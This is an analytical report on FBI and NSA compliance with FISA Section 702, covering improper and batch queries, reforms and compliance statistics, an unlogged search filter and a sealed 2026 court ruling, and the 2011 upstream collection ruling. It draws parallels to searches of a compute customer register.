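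Most of the evidence comes from lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division. They audit the FBI's searches, represent the government before the surveillance court, and must report every breach they discover to the court.

### The rise in improper searches and the 2018 ruling

For the first several years of the programme, the auditors found no significant problems with the FBI's searches. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), the fullest history of the subject, they began in about 2016 to find more and more searches that failed the legal test. At the time, FBI staff could search for either foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, and in either case needed specific facts suggesting that the search would find some. Many staff had instead searched for whole groups of people to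 see whether the data contained anything incriminating about them.

In 2018 Congress began requiring each agency to submit separate querying procedures to the court, which led the judges to examine the FBI's closely. On 18 October 2018 the court ruled that the procedures, as FBI staff carried them out, violated both Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment. It found that they did not meet the statute's minimization requirement because staff ran so many unjustified searches for Americans. On the Fourth Amendment question, it found a serious risk of unwarranted intrusion into the communications of a large number of Americans.

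The court also criticised the FBI's record-keeping. The CIA, the NSA and the NCTC already required their staff to write down why a search for an American was likely to find foreign intelligence. The FBI did not, so auditors often had little information with which to judge its searches. Outside lawyers appointed to advise the court suggested requiring FBI staff to write a short justification before they could read the results. The government appealed, and after a higher surveillance court upheld the ruling in part in 2019, the FBI adopted a version of this requirement. In practice, its staff mostly picked a stock reason from a menu.

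The menu did not solve the problem. In November 2020 the court learned that improper searches had been more widespread than it had believed, but it accepted that most of them came before the new system and that the pandemic had kept auditors from checking properly. By September 2021 the court was less patient and called the FBI's reading of the legal test "unreasonably lenient". The government had also reported that in three months FBI staff had run no searches for Americans purely to find evidence of a crime, which the court said "strains credulity".

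### The court's opinion of April 2022

The most detailed account of the searches is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2022), which Judge Rudolph Contreras issued on 21 April 2022. The government published a heavily redacted copy thirteen months later (ODNI, *Release of Documents Related to the 2021 FISA Section 702 Certification*, 2023). Many of the incidents in the opinion involved data collected under other parts of FISA, and the redactions often make it hard to tell which ones. But the government applied essentially the same test to all of this data, so the court treated a mistake about one kind as evidence of how staff handled the rest.

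In some of the earliest searches, between late 2016 and early 2020, FBI staff looked for people named in local police homicide reports, including victims, their next of kin and witnesses. The auditors saw no reason to expect the searches to return foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The FBI replied that searching for a victim's name was reasonably likely to return evidence of a crime simply because someone had killed that person.

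The FBI used similar reasoning about protesters. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, its staff ran a batch of searches for 133 people arrested in connection with civil unrest. They wanted to know whether the FBI had any counterterrorism information about these people, but knew of no specific link between any of them and terrorism. The FBI argued that the searches were likely to find evidence of a crime because the police had arrested these people. That reasoning would let an agent search foreign intelligence data for anyone arrested on any charge.

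After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, several FBI employees searched for people they suspected of taking part. One analyst, who had run thousands of names through FBI systems, couldn't remember why she had included raw FISA data in 13 of the searches. Another ran three batches of searches connected with a group involved in the attack, looking for foreign influence, though there was no sign of it for the terms she or he used. The court put the total for these batches at 23,132 searches, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. Nobody opened any raw Section 702 data as a result, as Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023) also reported.

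In a few other cases, FBI staff did read the messages they found. In January 2021, an analyst searched for someone presumed to be American and thought to have been at the Capitol, read an email the search returned, and decided it was irrelevant. That June, FBI staff opened messages about another suspect without the court order that Congress had required since 2018 for certain purely criminal investigations. As of September 2023, the FBI had never applied for such an order.

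In the best-known example, an analyst ran a single batch of searches for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, explaining that the campaign was a target of foreign influence. The auditors found that only eight of the search terms had sufficient ties to foreign influence activities. The court did not report any political motive, and the analyst's concern about the campaign may have been reasonable. But the analyst mistakenly treated suspicion about the campaign as suspicion of every donor.

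An internal FBI audit suggested that these were not isolated cases. It sampled 2,159 searches from the year to March 2021 and concluded that 82% met the legal test. After the Justice Department's lawyers followed up, the government reported more than 278,000 improper searches. This number covers searches of all raw FISA data, not only Section 702 data, though it is often quoted as a count of Section 702 violations.

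The court nevertheless approved the FBI's revised rules. It had no real concerns about the rules as written and said that its worry had always been how FBI staff would apply them. *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023), by the digital privacy group EPIC, emphasises the court's reference to "broad, suspicionless queries". The court did describe serious violations, but in approving the rules it relied on reforms that the FBI had begun only the previous summer.

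### Why so many searches broke the rules

One cause was a default setting in a system that FBI staff often used to search many databases at once. The system included Section 702 data unless the user opted out, because its designers wanted to make sure that nobody missed a warning of an attack. As a result, an employee who only wanted to check the FBI's own case files for a name would also search foreign intelligence, sometimes without realising it. The case-file search might be routine, but searching Section 702 data required specific facts that the employee didn't have.

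A batch job runs many search terms under one justification, so one bad decision can produce thousands of improper searches. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board give a hypothetical example of how auditors count these searches. Soldiers find a terrorist's phone abroad, and an analyst runs fifty phone numbers from its contact list in one batch. If auditors later conclude that there was no good reason to search for two of the numbers, they count all fifty searches as non-compliant.

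If the analyst had searched for the fifty numbers separately, only two searches would have counted as violations. Suppose the same office also ran 950 proper searches that month. Its non-compliance rate would be 0.2% (2 in 1,000) with separate searches and 5% (50 in 1,000) with the batch, although it searched for the same people. This counting rule gives staff a strong reason to check each term in a batch, but the totals can exaggerate how many people the FBI searched for without justification. In the donor case, by contrast, almost every term in the batch was unjustified.

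The legal test also caused trouble because the FBI and its auditors disagreed about what it meant, and even FBI managers sometimes defended searches that the auditors had rejected. The test requires a specific reason to expect results, but employees across the bureau treated a search of raw FISA data as part of a routine background check on anybody who came up in an investigation. In one group of searches in June 2020, staff checked potential informants for damaging information without any reason to suspect that it existed.

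Finally, staff did not have to give written reasons for their searches before 2019, and until late 2021 they could usually choose a stock explanation. Auditors often asked about searches that were weeks or months old, and staff had to answer from memory. The analyst who ran 13 searches, for example, had forgotten why. Having to write down a reason also makes people consider whether they have one.

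Poor labelling made the improper searches harder to detect. FBI staff must mark whether each search term identifies a US person, because that triggers extra protections. In 2021 the auditors found more than 60,000 wrongly labelled searches, and in over 90% of them staff had failed to mark a US person as one. Large batches of searches also accounted for many of these errors.

### The reforms and their measured effects

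The FBI introduced most of its reforms between 2021 and 2023, some voluntarily and others because the Justice Department ordered them or the court had criticised its practices. The 2024 reauthorization act made many of them law and added others. The table combines the findings of the Inspector General and the oversight board's staff.

| Reform | Introduced | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Staff must choose to include Section 702 data | June to August 2021 | Searches using US-person terms fell 93% between the halves of 2021, partly for other reasons |
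| FBI attorneys approve batch jobs | June 2021 for 100 or more searches, September 2023 for all | Tens of thousands of improper batch searches from 2019 to 2021, but only two that failed the legal test between September 2023 and the 2025 review |
| Staff write reasons in their own words | Autumn 2021, and before running the search since September 2023 | Share of audited searches failing the test fell from 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and under 1% in the year from April 2024 |
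| Senior approval for sensitive searches | March 2022 | No known failures of the legal test in the year from April 2024, but nine searches lacked proper approval |
| Compulsory yearly training | 2022 | No separate measurement |
| Penalties for careless searches | June 2023 | More than 800 cases by November 2024, with six findings of negligence |
| Attorney approval of every US-person search | April 2024 | 99.3% met the legal test in the first year |
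| Justice Department audit of every US-person search | April 2024 | No separate measurement |
| Near-total ban on searches solely for evidence of a crime | April 2024 | No improper searches of this kind reported since |

The reforms came so close together that the DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not try to calculate how much each one had contributed. The early results are particularly hard to interpret. FBI staff ran 3,171,012 searches using US-person terms in the first half of 2021 and 223,041 in the second half. The court, which looked at a shorter period, thought the new default setting was the only apparent explanation for the decline.

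The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff provide a better explanation for the 93% decline. Almost all of the 3.2 million searches came from large batches run by a single user, who was looking for American victims of a Russian attempt to break into critical infrastructure. The total would have fallen sharply when that work ended, whatever the default setting. The FBI also began requiring attorney approval for large batches in the same month it began changing the default. Many FBI staff had been searching Section 702 data by accident, so the new setting surely prevented a large number of searches, but the 93% decline cannot be used to estimate how many.

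### Counting the searches

The two half-year figures add up to about 3.4 million, the total the government originally announced for 2021. At that time the FBI counted every run of every search. *FBI Warrantless Searches of US Persons under FISA Over Reported*, a 2022 law-firm newsletter, explains that an employee who ran the same term five times added five to the total. The other agencies counted a repeated term only once.

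The FBI now counts unique search terms, and ODNI has recalculated earlier years to match. The new method gives 2,964,643 for 2021, which is not much lower than the old count because most of the terms in the giant batches were probably run only once. For 2022, it gives 119,383, compared with about 200,000 under the old method. The total then fell to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025. Each counting year runs from December to November.

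The new figures count search terms rather than people. Someone with two email addresses and a phone number could account for three terms, and a term can identify a company or a piece of infrastructure. The totals also leave out searches that staff made through a filter tool that did not record them. Still, the change in method cannot explain the drop of about 95% between 2022 and 2024, since both figures use the new method.

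Comparisons that mix the two methods exaggerate the decline. *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, a Just Security article by supporters of a warrant requirement, describes a fall of 97.5%, from more than 200,000 to 5,518. The exaggeration is small here, but it could matter more in an argument about a single year.

### How the auditors measured compliance

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board puts the FBI's compliance rate for the year after April 2024 at 98.66%. The Inspector General's underlying figures, 127 improper searches out of about 9,089, give a rate of 98.60%. The 9,089 searches include repeats, so the total is higher than the published count of search terms.

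The rate comes from a much more thorough review than earlier rates did. The FBI sends the Justice Department logs of its searches each week, and the department's lawyers review every search that FBI staff have labelled as a US-person search. They check each search's reason, approval and wording, and question the user when something is unclear. Before 2024 they reviewed samples from selected field offices, so one person's mistakes could distort the result. In the six months to May 2024, 5.29% of the audited searches were improper, but without a single analyst's errors the figure would have been 1.61%.

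Most of the 127 violations were minor. In 68 cases the search failed the legal test, but 37 of these were typing errors, which count as violations because there is no reason to search for a misspelled name. In another 13, staff forgot to narrow the search as they had promised or searched too broadly. Only 18 searches, about 0.2% of all searches, lacked sufficient facts, the main problem before 2022. Most of the remaining violations involved staff who had a good reason to search but had not obtained approval.

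The 98.66% rate depends on the FBI labelling searches correctly, because the department does not review every search that the FBI marks as concerning a foreigner. In one set of audits, its lawyers checked 10,667 such searches and found that 64, or only 0.6%, were really for US persons. But those 10,667 searches came from just 18 field offices and one headquarters division, over periods of two to three months. The whole bureau labelled fewer than 10,667 searches as US-person searches in a year. The rate could therefore omit a substantial number of mislabelled searches, although many of them would probably have met the legal test if staff had labelled them correctly.

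### More searches for politicians, journalists and religious leaders

The FBI calls a search sensitive if it concerns a politician, political organisation, journalist, news outlet, or prominent religious figure or group. An FBI attorney can approve searches about religious figures or groups, but only the Deputy Director can approve the others. Sensitive searches rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, while all searches for US persons rose by about a third.

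The FBI has not formally studied why these searches increased. It told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff that the likely causes were "significant operational need" and greater familiarity with the rules, which could mean that staff now feel more confident about requesting these searches. "Significant operational need" is too vague to evaluate. The FBI would have good reasons to search for the names of journalists or members of Congress if a foreign government hacked or tried to influence them, and many other legitimate investigations would also justify such searches. But an increase in politically motivated searches would raise the numbers in the same way.

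The approval process is therefore important, and outsiders cannot easily tell how strict it is. Former Deputy Director Paul Abbate told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he reviewed each request in detail and had refused several. Another witness remembered two or three refusals. The FBI could not provide examples because it records only the requests that the Deputy Director approves. The Inspector General recommended recording refusals too, and said a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI replied that this would take more resources without further protecting Americans' privacy. That reply is weak because a record of refusals is the simplest evidence that the Deputy Director is actually evaluating the requests.

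Congress also barred political appointees from approving these searches. Dan Bongino, who became Deputy Director in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee, but the FBI said it had appointed him to a career position through its usual process. The Inspector General found no violation of the ban. The review covered only Bongino's first month in the job, and he declined to be interviewed.

### The limits of the 2025 review, and "audit fatigue"

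The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General concluded that the widespread improper searching of a few years earlier appeared to have stopped, but was careful not to say that the problem was over. Its review covered only one year, from 20 April 2024 to 20 April 2025. Its staff interviewed 26 people from the FBI and the department but did not assess whether individual searches were legal. They relied on the judgments of the department's lawyers, who start from FBI logs and have no independent access to the FBI's search systems.

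This doesn't make the findings unreliable, since the same lawyers uncovered most of the earlier violations and reported them to the court even though this was embarrassing for the government. But the review rechecked their results and was not a separate audit, so it could not have found an error in how they apply the law.

The checks may also weaken. Under the 2024 act as passed, the department's duty to audit every search was due to end by 20 April 2026. The Inspector General recommended that the department continue anyway, and the FBI said it would keep working with the lawyers to review every search for a US person. The FBI's own audit office has had staffing problems since it opened. During the review, its national security unit had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies, and in 2025 the FBI moved to merge the office into another division.

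Some witnesses worried instead that there were now too many checks. They said "audit fatigue" was discouraging staff from running searches they should run. Agents must complete a long form before they search for an American and may then have to answer questions from two sets of auditors, and many searches find nothing. Some employees say colleagues who lose access after a mistake are in "FISA jail", although only six of the more than 800 cases had ended in a finding of negligence.

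It is hard to know how serious this reluctance is. Every user the Inspector General's staff interviewed denied being reluctant themselves, and the accounts of reluctance were all about other people. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has analysed why searches declined, and the review gives no example of a threat that the FBI missed as a result, though missed connections are difficult to notice. The department has also heard that some staff read through Section 702 data by hand to avoid running a search. This would be slow and could be worse for privacy, since a person scrolling through a target's messages may see more Americans' correspondence than someone looking for one name.

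### The dispute over warrants

Many reformers argue that a judge, not an FBI attorney, should approve searches for Americans' messages. In 2024, a proposal to require this fell one vote short in the House. Courts have disagreed about whether such a search is a new intrusion.

Reformers rely mainly on the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a New York resident whom the FBI arrested in 2011 on his way to join a terrorist group in Pakistan. In 2019 the Second Circuit, one of the three federal appeals courts that have upheld incidental collection, held that courts must assess searches of the stored data under the Fourth Amendment separately from its collection. It sent the case back to the trial court to find out what searches the government had run. The trial judge later ruled that the searches had been unconstitutional because the government had neither a warrant nor a valid exception to the warrant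 requirement. She still allowed the evidence because the officials had acted in good faith.

The surveillance court, by contrast, rejected the argument in 2015 that each search needs its own constitutional justification. It considered instead whether the programme as a whole was reasonable, including its rules for searching. Under this approach, improper searches can still make the programme unconstitutional, as the court found in 2018, but the remedy is to improve the rules and their enforcement. The court could therefore describe the donor and protester searches in April 2022 and still approve the FBI's new procedures without requiring warrants.

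If the court is right to assess the programme as a whole, the recent improvement in compliance, to a rate near 99%, is strong evidence that the programme is now reasonable, but the rate is mostly irrelevant if each search must be judged separately. An FBI attorney's approval may prevent mistakes, but the attorney works for the agency that wants the information, and the Fourth Amendment normally requires an independent judge.

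The argument is also about whether the courts could handle the applications. When the FBI was running hundreds of thousands of searches a year, the government could reasonably say that warrants would overwhelm the courts. Just Security argues that the decline in searches has removed this objection. Most of the proposals would let the FBI check whether an American had been in contact with a target before it applied for a warrant to read the messages. The article estimates from government statistics that this would eliminate 62% to 98% of the applications. At the 2025 level of 7,413 search terms, that would leave about 150 to 2,800 applications a year. The courts could probably cope with either number, but 2,800 would be a lot of work if the surveillance court's eleven judges had to handle them alone.

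The stronger objection to requiring a warrant is that the FBI could not show probable cause for searches that looked for victims rather than suspects, like the batches of early 2021. Supporters of a warrant answer that their proposals include exceptions for legitimate security needs. A well-drafted exception for victims could resolve much of the problem, but a broad one might also cover a search like the one for the 19,000 donors, whom the analyst could have described as potential victims of foreign influence.

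Supporters also argue that warrants would end audit fatigue. They say a judge would refuse an application that lacked sufficient evidence, so agents would not have to fear punishment for a mistake, and the FBI could drop some of its internal checks. This is plausible for agents who worry about discipline, but less convincing for those who dislike the paperwork, because a warrant application would presumably take more work than the current form.

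### The same failure with cloud customers' records

The equivalent failure with a compute customer register would be to search the whole customer list by default or in a single batch. An agency might connect the register to its general search system, so that an employee who looked up a job applicant or a witness would also see which cloud services that person paid for, how many chips they rented and where they signed in from. Or an analyst who learned that a foreign government was using one start-up to obtain chips might run every customer of the same provider against the agency's other databases, citing "possible foreign links" for all of them. That reason would be valid for the start-up but baseless for nearly all the other customers, as it was for the campaign donors. Agencies would probably be more tempted to search this broadly than with Section 702, because a register is already a list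 of names in a standard format, and a search of it would always find something.

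## The unrecorded FBI search filter and the unpublished 2026 court ruling

The FBI's recent compliance rate of nearly 99% covers only the searches that its software recorded as searches. From 2014 until early 2025, one of the bureau's main systems for FISA data had a filter that let staff pull up a single American's messages without recording a search. The FBI has since rebuilt that tool. But in March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly found similar problems with other tools at several agencies, in a ruling that the government has not published.

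### How the participants filter worked

An FBI analyst would begin with an ordinary search, such as one for a foreign target's email account. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2025 opinion, the system then listed the "participants", the people who had been in contact with the target. The drop-down version also showed how many times each participant appeared in the results. When the analyst picked a participant, the system displayed that person's messages.

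If the foreign purchasing manager in the earlier hypothetical case had exchanged 4,000 messages with 60 people, an analyst with a good reason to search for him would have seen the Ohio engineer listed among them, perhaps with the number 37 beside her name, and could have opened her messages in a click or two. Typing her address into the normal search box would have brought up the usual prompts for a written reason and approval. The filter had no such prompts and did not log her address as a search term.

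The Justice Department's lawyers concluded that each time someone used the filter to pick a participant, the software ran a new search of the raw data with that person's account as the search term. If the person was American, all the rules on US-person searches applied. The FBI had regarded the filter as a way of arranging results that staff already had. On the screen, picking a name from a menu looks much like sorting emails by date, which is not a new search.

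This reasoning depends on how the engineers built the tool. If the software had simply hidden the manager's other 3,963 messages, the same click might not have counted as a query, even though the analyst would have read the same emails.

The filter was older than most of the rules it bypassed, and Congress did not define a query until 2018. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff, the Justice Department's lawyers first questioned the filter in August 2024, during a review of a field office. The court then ordered the government to report on it. In February 2025 the department decided that the filter ran queries, and the FBI switched it off that month. Engineers rebuilt it so that each use brings up the standard prompts and counts as a search, and the FBI switched it back on later in 2025.

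The old version therefore stayed in use for about six months after the lawyers first raised the problem. The new compulsory audits could not have exposed it, because the auditors work from search logs.

### Two readings of the missing searches

Nobody knows how often FBI staff used the filter to look at Americans' messages. The Justice Department told the court that it had no historical data for judging whether the searches were proper.

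The oversight board's staff think the risk to privacy was probably minimal, because the filter nearly always returned messages that the original search had already found. An analyst who could read all 4,000 of the manager's messages could have found the engineer's 37 by scrolling. The Justice Department similarly told its Inspector General that if the original search was proper, most of the filter searches would probably have met the legal test too, since each was a narrower version of the original.

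The department's argument is weaker than it sounds because the legal test applies to each search separately, and a narrow search can fail where a wider one passes. For example, 200 of the manager's messages might be with six suppliers about pumps for the weapons programme, while another 300 might be to a cousin in Chicago about family matters. A search for the manager would be justified, but a search for the cousin would need its own reason.

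The department conceded that some filter searches may have broken the rules, including the special rules for politicians, journalists and religious leaders. It said its inquiry had found nothing that affirmatively showed a search that broke them. This is only mildly reassuring, because the filter had not kept a log for the inquiry to examine.

Brennan Center writers draw a harsher conclusion in Just Security. They say the published totals of US-person searches for 2024 and 2025 are incomplete and the true totals are unknown. Both years are affected because the FBI's counting year starts in December and the filter ran until February 2025. They add that staff who used the filter probably skipped the approvals and written reasons that Congress had just required, and that the department could not audit searches it did not know about. They also suspect that other agencies, or other FBI systems,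 had similar tools.

The missing searches don't by themselves discredit the fall in the FBI's totals since 2021. The filter was available throughout those years, so omitting its searches lowered every total. The decline would be misleading only if staff turned to the filter as ordinary searches became more burdensome, which may have happened, but there are no data to test it. The compliance rate for the year from April 2024 is more clearly incomplete, because the filter's searches went unrecorded for about ten of those twelve months.

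The board's staff are probably right that analysts saw few messages they could not have opened anyway. But the search rules exist because an American's life is much easier to examine when software gathers all of that person's messages than when they are scattered among thousands of others. The Brennan Center has the better argument on this point and on the reliability of the statistics.

### Other software that escaped the records

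The March 2025 opinion describes other tools that raised similar problems. The FBI had set up standing alerts that automatically marked stored messages, and the alerts may themselves have run searches. The bureau's deletion software treated any marked item as if somebody had reviewed it, so the FBI could end up keeping it longer than the rules allowed. One alert marked messages as empty, sometimes wrongly, for instance when an email had no text but did have names in its header. The FBI turned that alert off in October 2024. It cannot tell how much it kept too long, because it cannot distinguish automatic markings from others. The court thought the amount was probably small.

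At the NSA, a system automatically searched Section 702 data for accounts that the agency was already monitoring under Executive Order 12333, the 1981 order that governs much American spying abroad. Nobody confirmed that these searches met the Section 702 test, and the order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. The government said suspending the searches would "significantly degrade" the NSA's work. In December 2024 the government concluded that the searches were proper because the NSA's policies kept its targets within FISA's definition. The court did not think the evidence fully supported this conclusion and asked for more evidence.

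The FBI could give a much better account of a different software failure. A coding error in a November 2020 update stopped one of its systems from deleting old emails and chats without attachments, so it kept about 72 million items past their deadline. The bureau later reported that staff had opened 130,514 items after their deletion dates and shared information from them 193 times. This was a serious breach, but the FBI could say what its staff had done, presumably because the system recorded each time someone opened an item. It has no comparable figures for the participants filter.

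In 2024 Congress asked for a study of whether software could monitor the FBI's compliance in near real time. The study concluded in May 2025 that the bureau lacked the resources to introduce such a system within a year, and even then it could check only actions that the FBI's software recorded.

### What people say the March 2026 ruling found

No part of the 2026 ruling is public. Outsiders know about it only from unclassified talking points that the administration sent to Congress, unnamed people who spoke to reporters, and senators who cannot publicly describe its classified details.

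The ruling's existence and timing are the best-established facts about it. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, reproduces a letter from the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee confirming that the court issued an opinion and order on 17 March 2026 and that the Justice Department delivered them to Congress in April. According to the talking points quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), the government's "proposed approach" to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies". The government had until 16 April to appeal or to correct them. That is 30 days after the ruling, the time the statute allows for correcting a deficiency once the court finds one. The court therefore probably made a formal finding against the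 tools, even though it let collection continue for another year.

The details about the filters come from anonymous sources. Savage and Barnes (2026) reported in the New York Times, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the ruling concerned tools that narrow the results of a search for a foreigner to the messages of particular people who had been in contact with that foreigner. The court reportedly held that using such a tool to find an American's messages counts as a search for that American, and that the agencies must rebuild the tools or, apparently, stop using them. The source said the problem extended across the intelligence agencies and included another FBI tool. Nextgov/FCW said it had not independently confirmed the account of the required changes.

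An anonymous source told the Washington Post, in a report reprinted in the Daily Herald as *Powerful surveillance program faces obstacles as renewal deadline looms*, that the government did not consider filtering to be a query and so did not count it. If so, the agencies made the same assumption that the Justice Department had rejected for the participants filter a year earlier. They may have had a reason, since the department's decision depended on how one system worked, and other tools might filter results without running a new search. The court's reported reasoning would apply whether or not a tool runs a new search.

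The accounts differ on how serious the problem was. The talking points describe a possible flaw in a proposed approach, which could mean that the court mainly disliked the planned remedy. Wyden, who has seen the ruling, describes actual violations. In a letter to colleagues on 13 April, Wyden (2026) said the ruling "found major compliance problems". He said on the Senate floor that it had found serious violations of Americans' constitutional rights, according to The Intercept (2026). In another letter on 3 June, Wyden (2026) referred to "serious abuses" and directed senators to a classified letter that set them out. He is campaigning for major changes to the law, and it is unclear from these phrases whether he means the filters or something else. But any senator could have checked his description against the ruling, so inventing it would have been risky.

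The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) goes further than the press reports it relies on, saying that the FBI used the second tool "seemingly with DOJ's blessing" and that the 2025 search totals for the FBI, NSA and CIA are all incomplete. The claim about the totals follows if the reports are right, but the remark about the Justice Department is a guess. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel who supports the programme, told the Post that the court's concern showed that oversight was working. His view has some support, since a judge did examine the tools and object. The favourable report that the oversight board's staff published on 2 April 2026 assessed only the procedures that the court had approved up to 2025.

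### The missed publication deadline

Senator Ron Wyden tried to get the ruling published before Congress voted on a long renewal. When Congress passed a 45-day extension on 30 April, Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chairman, and Mark Warner, its senior Democrat, promised him they would ask the government to publish the ruling within 15 days. The government was free to refuse because Cotton had blocked a version of the extension that would have required the ruling's release, as The American Prospect (2026) reported. The government did not publish it by 15 May, and Wyden's office complained that the request had been ignored.

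The law also requires the government to finish its declassification review within 180 days, a period that in this case ended in mid-September. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported on 24 September that the deadline had passed almost two weeks earlier. The government met the deadline the year before, when ODNI (2025) released the opinion of 18 March 2025 on 12 September, two days early.

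The new ruling may be harder to declassify if it describes NSA and CIA tools as well as the FBI's. Still, the government published an account of the participants filter in 2025 by blacking out the name of the system, and it could presumably do something similar with this ruling. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. The missed deadline supports the claim that it broke the law, but its motive is harder to establish while the ruling is secret.

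EPIC requested the ruling in October under the Freedom of Information Act, got no response, and sued ODNI in federal court in Washington on 24 November. EPIC argues that the order is now the only legal document keeping the surveillance going, since the statute expired in June. The government normally has 30 days to answer such a suit, so its reply is probably not due until late December. The Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified information, so a judge may order a redacted version or a timetable rather than full disclosure.

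The government has said little publicly about the order. In its talking points, it said it was "working expeditiously to understand the mission impact." In April the Daily Caller News Foundation, citing the New York Times, reported that the Justice Department was appealing. The government has apparently not announced the result of the appeal, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies have rebuilt the tools. Congress may vote on renewal this month without any public account of the ruling.

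### Unlogged lookups in a customer register

A compute customer register would have the same problem if a tool showed an official one customer's records without logging a search for that customer. An official with good reason to look up a reseller in Singapore might open a dashboard, sort its clients by chip hours and click on an American start-up, while the log recorded only the reseller's name. An AI search tool could leave many more searches unlogged. If the official asked it which of the provider's customers looked like front companies, it might go through thousands of accounts and return a list of five, and the agency might record this as one question or not at all. An auditor who checked every logged search could then truthfully report nearly perfect compliance, without knowing that the software had examined the other customers.

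## Collection that went beyond its legal limits: internet traffic and telephone records

The FBI's improper and unlogged searches involved data that the agencies had mostly collected lawfully, but in two other cases the NSA held data it should never have received. For years, its equipment on internet cables collected tens of thousands of purely domestic messages annually because the equipment could not separate them from the messages the agency wanted. Later, telephone companies sent the NSA call records that no court order covered. In 2018 the NSA began deleting all the records the companies had sent since 2015 because it could not identify the ones it should not have received.

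The telephone records are more like cloud computing customers' data, because companies kept them for their own business and they contained no message content. The internet case is better documented because the surveillance court made the NSA estimate how much it had wrongly collected.

### Whole bundles from the internet backbone

In 2011 the NSA was collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702. About 91% came from companies that run email and similar services, which handed over the messages of targeted accounts. The other 9% came from "upstream" collection, in which the NSA intercepts traffic as it crosses the internet backbone, the high-capacity links that connect networks.

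The NSA could not request a particular account's data from a backbone link, so its devices scanned the passing data for a target's selector, such as an email address, and collected any "transaction" that contained it. A transaction is a set of data packets that travel together and that a computer can read as a unit. It might be a single email or a bundle of many messages, such as the batch a webmail service sends when someone opens their inbox. If one message in a bundle contained the selector, the NSA received the whole bundle, because its devices generally could not tell a bundle from a single message at the moment of collection.

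The NSA collected messages sent to or from a selector. It also collected messages that only mentioned one, a practice known as "about" collection. Suppose the pump engineer in Ohio emails a colleague in Indiana and includes the foreign purchasing manager's address in the text. The NSA could have collected that email because it contains the manager's selector, even though neither the engineer nor the colleague is a target or abroad.

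The law forbids the NSA from intentionally collecting a message if it knows at the time that the sender and all the recipients are in the United States, so the agency filtered out traffic that appeared to be domestic. But an email usually travels in several legs, and the data on each leg shows only the internet addresses at its two ends. If the engineer's email passed through a server in another country on its way to Indiana, the filter could treat it as foreign.

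The government told the court that upstream collection could obtain valuable communications that it could not get any other way. An intelligence agency would understandably want to read a message in which two unknown people discuss a target. But the devices found such messages by matching text, which is also how they collected the engineer's email to Indiana.

### What the court learned in 2011

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved Section 702 collection in eight earlier proceedings without knowing about the bundles. The NSA had been collecting them since before the first approval in 2008, but the government did not disclose them until 2 May 2011, in a letter it called a "clarification". After five months of written questions and a hearing, Judge John Bates issued the court's *Memorandum Opinion* on 3 October 2011.

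Bates wanted to know how many wholly domestic messages the NSA was collecting. Upstream collection had produced 13.25 million transactions in the first half of 2011, too many to read, so NSA staff examined a random sample of 50,440. Of these, 5,081 were bundles of messages and the rest were single messages. Ten of the bundles contained at least one wholly domestic message that had nothing to do with a target. From this the NSA estimated that it collected between 2,000 and 10,000 such bundles a year. The range is wide because the estimate is based on only ten cases.

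The NSA did not count the wholly domestic messages among the single messages. After the court pressed it, the agency said only that they should be no more common there than in the bundles. Bates therefore did the calculation himself, using the rate for the bundles:

10 ÷ 5,081 ≈ 0.197%

0.197% of 11,925,000 single messages ≈ 23,000 in six months, or up to 46,000 a year.

The figure of 46,000 is an upper limit based on an untested assumption, though it is often repeated as a finding. The true number could have been much lower. The 46,000 figure is also separate from the 2,000 to 10,000 bundles.

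The bundles could also contain international messages that Americans had sent to people other than the target. The likelihood depended on who the "active user" was, meaning the person whose account was exchanging the bundle with a service provider. If the active user was the target, the target had presumably taken part in every message in the bundle. Otherwise, most of the messages could be between other people.

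| Active user | Bundles collected per year | Likely content |
|---|---|---|
| The target, abroad | 300,000 to 400,000 | Messages to or from the target |
| Someone else, in the United States | 7,000 to 8,000 | Mostly messages with other people in the United States |
| Someone else, abroad | 1.3 to 1.4 million | Mostly foreigners' messages, with some involving Americans |
| Unknown | 97,000 to 140,000 | Impossible to say |

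Bates considered the unknown group the most problematic because he could presume nothing about it. He also noted that if only 1% of the bundles from other people abroad contained one unrelated message involving an American, they would add more than 10,000 such messages a year.

### Why a small percentage was still unlawful

The government argued that the number of protected messages was tiny compared with everything the NSA collected upstream. Bates agreed that the proportion was small, but he said that the court also had to consider the absolute number, and that tens of thousands of private messages a year was a very large number.

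The government also called this collection incidental. The engineer who sent the price quotation had written to a target, but the people in these bundles had neither been in contact with a target nor mentioned one. The NSA had their messages only because those messages were bundled with another that it was looking for. Bates concluded that the security reasons for keeping a target's correspondence did not justify keeping theirs.

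Bates did not find that the NSA had broken the ban on intentionally collecting domestic messages. The ban covers only messages the agency knows are domestic when it collects them, and the NSA stayed within it because its devices could not identify a domestic message inside a bundle. But Bates ruled that the NSA's plan for handling the bundles afterwards violated both the statute's minimization requirement and the Fourth Amendment. The agency intended to keep most of them for at least five years, unmarked and open to its analysts, and to destroy only those in which someone happened to recognise a domestic message.

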